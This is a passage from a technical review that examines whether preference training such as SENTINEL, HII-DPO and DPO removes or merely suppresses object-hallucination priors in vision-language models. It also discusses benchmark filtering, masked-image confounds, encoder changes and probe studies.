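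Even these figures may exaggerate the contrast, because averages don't show differences between pictures. Suppose the untrained model has a 99% chance of mentioning the hidden object in a third of the pictures and a 53% chance in the rest. The average is 68%, as in MOH. If training lowers the log odds by 3.0 for every picture, the chances fall to 83% and 5%, and the average falls to 31%. So training that affects the log odds equally for every picture could leave a rate not far below the measured 38.8%.

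The 38.8% doesn't apply to masked pictures in general, because the filter kept only pictures that made every tested model fail at least half the time. Estimating how common the problem is would require knowing how many masked pictures the filter rejected. The filter may also exaggerate the benefit of training, because it selected pictures on which LLaVA-1.5 itself failed. A retrained model that made just as many errors, but on other pictures, would score better here. Some pictures probably passed partly by luck, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned the hidden object in only 47% of descriptions, although the filter for its family required 50%.

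Whether the reports can be attributed to the scene depends partly on the masks. A mask hides the train without showing empty track, so the masked area gives almost no evidence about whether a train is there. Its position and outline may even suggest one. In one published example, the mask hides a bench in a park. The model without HII-DPO training reported the bench. The HII-DPO version did not, but it treated the mask as part of the scene, describing the area around a tree trunk as a black background.

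The wording of the requests partly meets this objection. The yes/no question asks about a "visible" object, and the published examples tell the model to describe only visible objects. A model that reports the train is therefore wrong even if it has reasonably inferred that the mask covers one. But Yang and colleagues give no human answers to show how clear the pictures are to people.

MOH also lacks questions about objects that don't fit the scene, so a model might answer "yes" about a hidden train because it answers "yes" to most questions. This is unlikely to be the full explanation. On HalluScope's unmasked photographs, the SENTINEL version of LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" about four times as often for absent objects that often appear with something pictured as for random objects.

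The premise about removal also has a problem, because the model may still have good reason to expect the removed object. A mask over the only place where a sink could be blocks the view, as the man in front of the worktop does, so the room probably does have a sink. A model with a perfectly accurate prior could then fail MOH by reporting what it infers instead of what is visible. An inpainted picture of an unbroken worktop would test removal better, because it contains evidence against the sink.

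A model could also keep reporting hidden objects after training had partly removed the prior. SENTINEL nearly halved the description rate, and a weaker prior could explain some of that drop. HalluScope is again more informative, because G, the gap between companions and random objects, barely changed there. The conclusion is therefore probably right for SENTINEL and this model, but HalluScope supports it better than MOH does.

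### Whether HII-DPO is a counterexample

HII-DPO lowered both MOH rates much further than SENTINEL did, but its training and test pictures have the same kind of mask, and the same detector located the objects in both, so the result may not show that preference training can remove a prior. On the ordinary, unmasked pictures of Object HalBench, the two methods differ little. If the benchmark had its usual 300 requests, HII-DPO's 4.0% is 12 faulty descriptions, and the 4.3% reported in the SENTINEL paper is 13.

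Even the 4.0% may be somewhat optimistic. The team tried three settings for how confident the detector must be before the program masks an object, and used the one with the best results. The other two gave 7.2% and 9.3% on ordinary pictures, both worse than SENTINEL.

The 13B results also suggest that the effect depends on the question format. HII-DPO, which trains only on descriptions, cut the description rate by 74% but the yes/no rate by 37%, leaving the latter well above Re-Align's. A weaker prior should help in both formats, so this pattern fits suppression better than removal. It isn't decisive, since the untrained Qwen models' rates already differed between formats.

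A fairer test would give the HII-DPO model both inpainted pictures and the original photographs, and ask about expected and unrelated objects. The originals would show how often the model now misses a sink that is present. POPEv2 includes originals alongside images with black rectangles over objects. On that benchmark, the LLaVA-1.5 version trained with Obliviate gave fewer false alarms mostly because its criterion for answering yes became stricter.

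The age of the base models also limits the argument, since LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023. SENTINEL's developers trained newer models too, and the share of faulty descriptions fell from 15.0% to 4.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but they used ordinary pictures. The models that Luo and colleagues tested in 2026 still reported many missing parts as present. Similar errors therefore persist in current models, but we can't tell what preference training did without comparing versions from before and after it.

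### Effects of preference training on the image encoder

Preference training can change more than a model's choice of words. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains only on the preferred answers. They combined Qwen2.5 language models with SigLIP2 encoders and first trained each combination on 3.2 million examples. They then trained one copy of each with DPO and another with SFT on the same 20,000 examples. All parameters could change, including the encoder's.

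The team then removed the language model and trained a linear classifier on the image features to recognise ImageNet classes. In two combinations, the classifier was 1.83 and 1.96 points more accurate with features from the DPO version than with those from the SFT version. In another test, a small network had to identify what each patch of an image showed. DPO's advantage there was 1.08 points for the 336-pixel CLIP encoder, the type used in LLaVA-1.5.

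The difference persisted when the team froze the encoder and attached a new language model. The average score over 16 tests was 52.4 with the original SigLIP2 encoder, 54.6 with the SFT version and 55.6 with the DPO version. This is good evidence that part of the improvement lies in the encoder, although DPO itself added less than the training both versions shared.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO, which scores several answers to the same question against one another. ImageNet accuracy using the encoder's features was 1.93 points higher than after supervised fine-tuning.

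They also tested two small models on POPE. The false-alarm rates and d' in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming half the questions are about objects that are in the image.

| Language model | Training | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | SFT | 79.6% | 9.1% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | DPO | 82.1% | 5.5% | 2.5 |
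| 1.5 billion parameters | SFT | 81.0% | 6.2% | 2.4 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | DPO | 80.0% | 4.6% | 2.5 |

With the smaller language model, DPO gave more hits and fewer false alarms than SFT, which a stricter criterion alone can't explain. With the larger model, much of the difference comes from DPO's stricter criterion.

None of these tests measures a co-occurrence prior. A classifier can use the background to recognise an ImageNet class, so better features could include better information about the setting. The patch test is more relevant because it requires information about what is where, but it doesn't test whether a model detects that an expected object is missing. The POPE figures don't separate objects that often appear with those in the image from random objects.

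The comparison with SFT also has limits. It shows that DPO produced better features than SFT, but not how much either method changed the features the model had before this stage. DPO also uses two answers per question while SFT uses one, an imbalance Song and colleagues acknowledge. DPO kept its advantage on general tests when limited to fewer examples. The training data covered general, science and document questions, among others, and did not specifically target hallucinations.

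### Training methods that leave the encoder unchanged

Many methods for reducing hallucination can't produce this effect because they don't train the encoder. SENTINEL adjusts only the language model, through small added matrices, and sets the projector's learning rate to zero. HII-DPO's published settings are the same. The language model therefore receives the same vectors for a given picture before and after SENTINEL's training, so any improvement has to come from how it uses them.

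SENTINEL may still do more than change the model's wording. Ling and colleagues improved answers about odd scenes by training only the language model, using text, so a language model can learn to use evidence it previously ignored. But SENTINEL can't recover details that the encoder loses, such as those that distinguish an empty worktop from one with a small sink.

*CHiP* (2025) reports that most approaches freeze the encoder during preference training. In its experiments with LLaVA, ordinary DPO led to fewer hallucinations when the encoder was also trained. Its own method, which adds comparisons between pictures and more detailed comparisons between texts, did not benefit from this change. The paper suggests that too many training goals may have interfered with one another.

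*MCM-DPO* (2025), which covers image descriptions for web pages and social media, argues that freezing the encoder limits how well a model combines pictures and text. It compares the four combinations of freezing or training the encoder during supervised fine-tuning and during preference training. Unlike the other hallucination methods, Feng and colleagues' PEA-DPO trains all parameters. Changes in the encoder could therefore contribute to its large reduction in hallucinations, but their experiments don't isolate that effect.

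Reinforcement learning setups also differ in whether they update the encoder. Of the seven public codebases that Song and colleagues list, four update it and three freeze it, including LLaVA-RLHF, which trains a model for conversations about images. Whether a result about encoders applies to a particular model therefore depends on its training settings as well as the training method.

### Six training methods compared in text models

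The choice of training method also affects what happens inside the language model. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six such methods to three text models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to tell preferred from rejected answers using the models' hidden states.

DPO and ORPO (which combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning) made the two kinds of answer harder to separate in Llama-3.2 and Qwen3. GRPO and KTO, which learn from single answers marked as good or bad, made them easier to separate. PPO, an older form of reinforcement learning, and SimPO, a relative of DPO, had little effect. The effects also varied between the three models.

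Llama-3.2's average score on a conversation test rose slightly after DPO, from 6.33 to 6.45, so a lower probe score doesn't mean that DPO made the models worse. After ORPO, the conversation score fell to 2.12, so general damage to that model may explain its lower probe scores. Sinha and colleagues did not test whether the patterns they found cause the models' answers.

The probes measured which answer people or other models would prefer, not whether an object is in a picture. The study therefore can't show whether DPO preserves the information that a worktop is empty. But it gives a reason not to assume that a finding about DPO in LLaVA-1.5 also holds for a newer vision-language model trained with GRPO.
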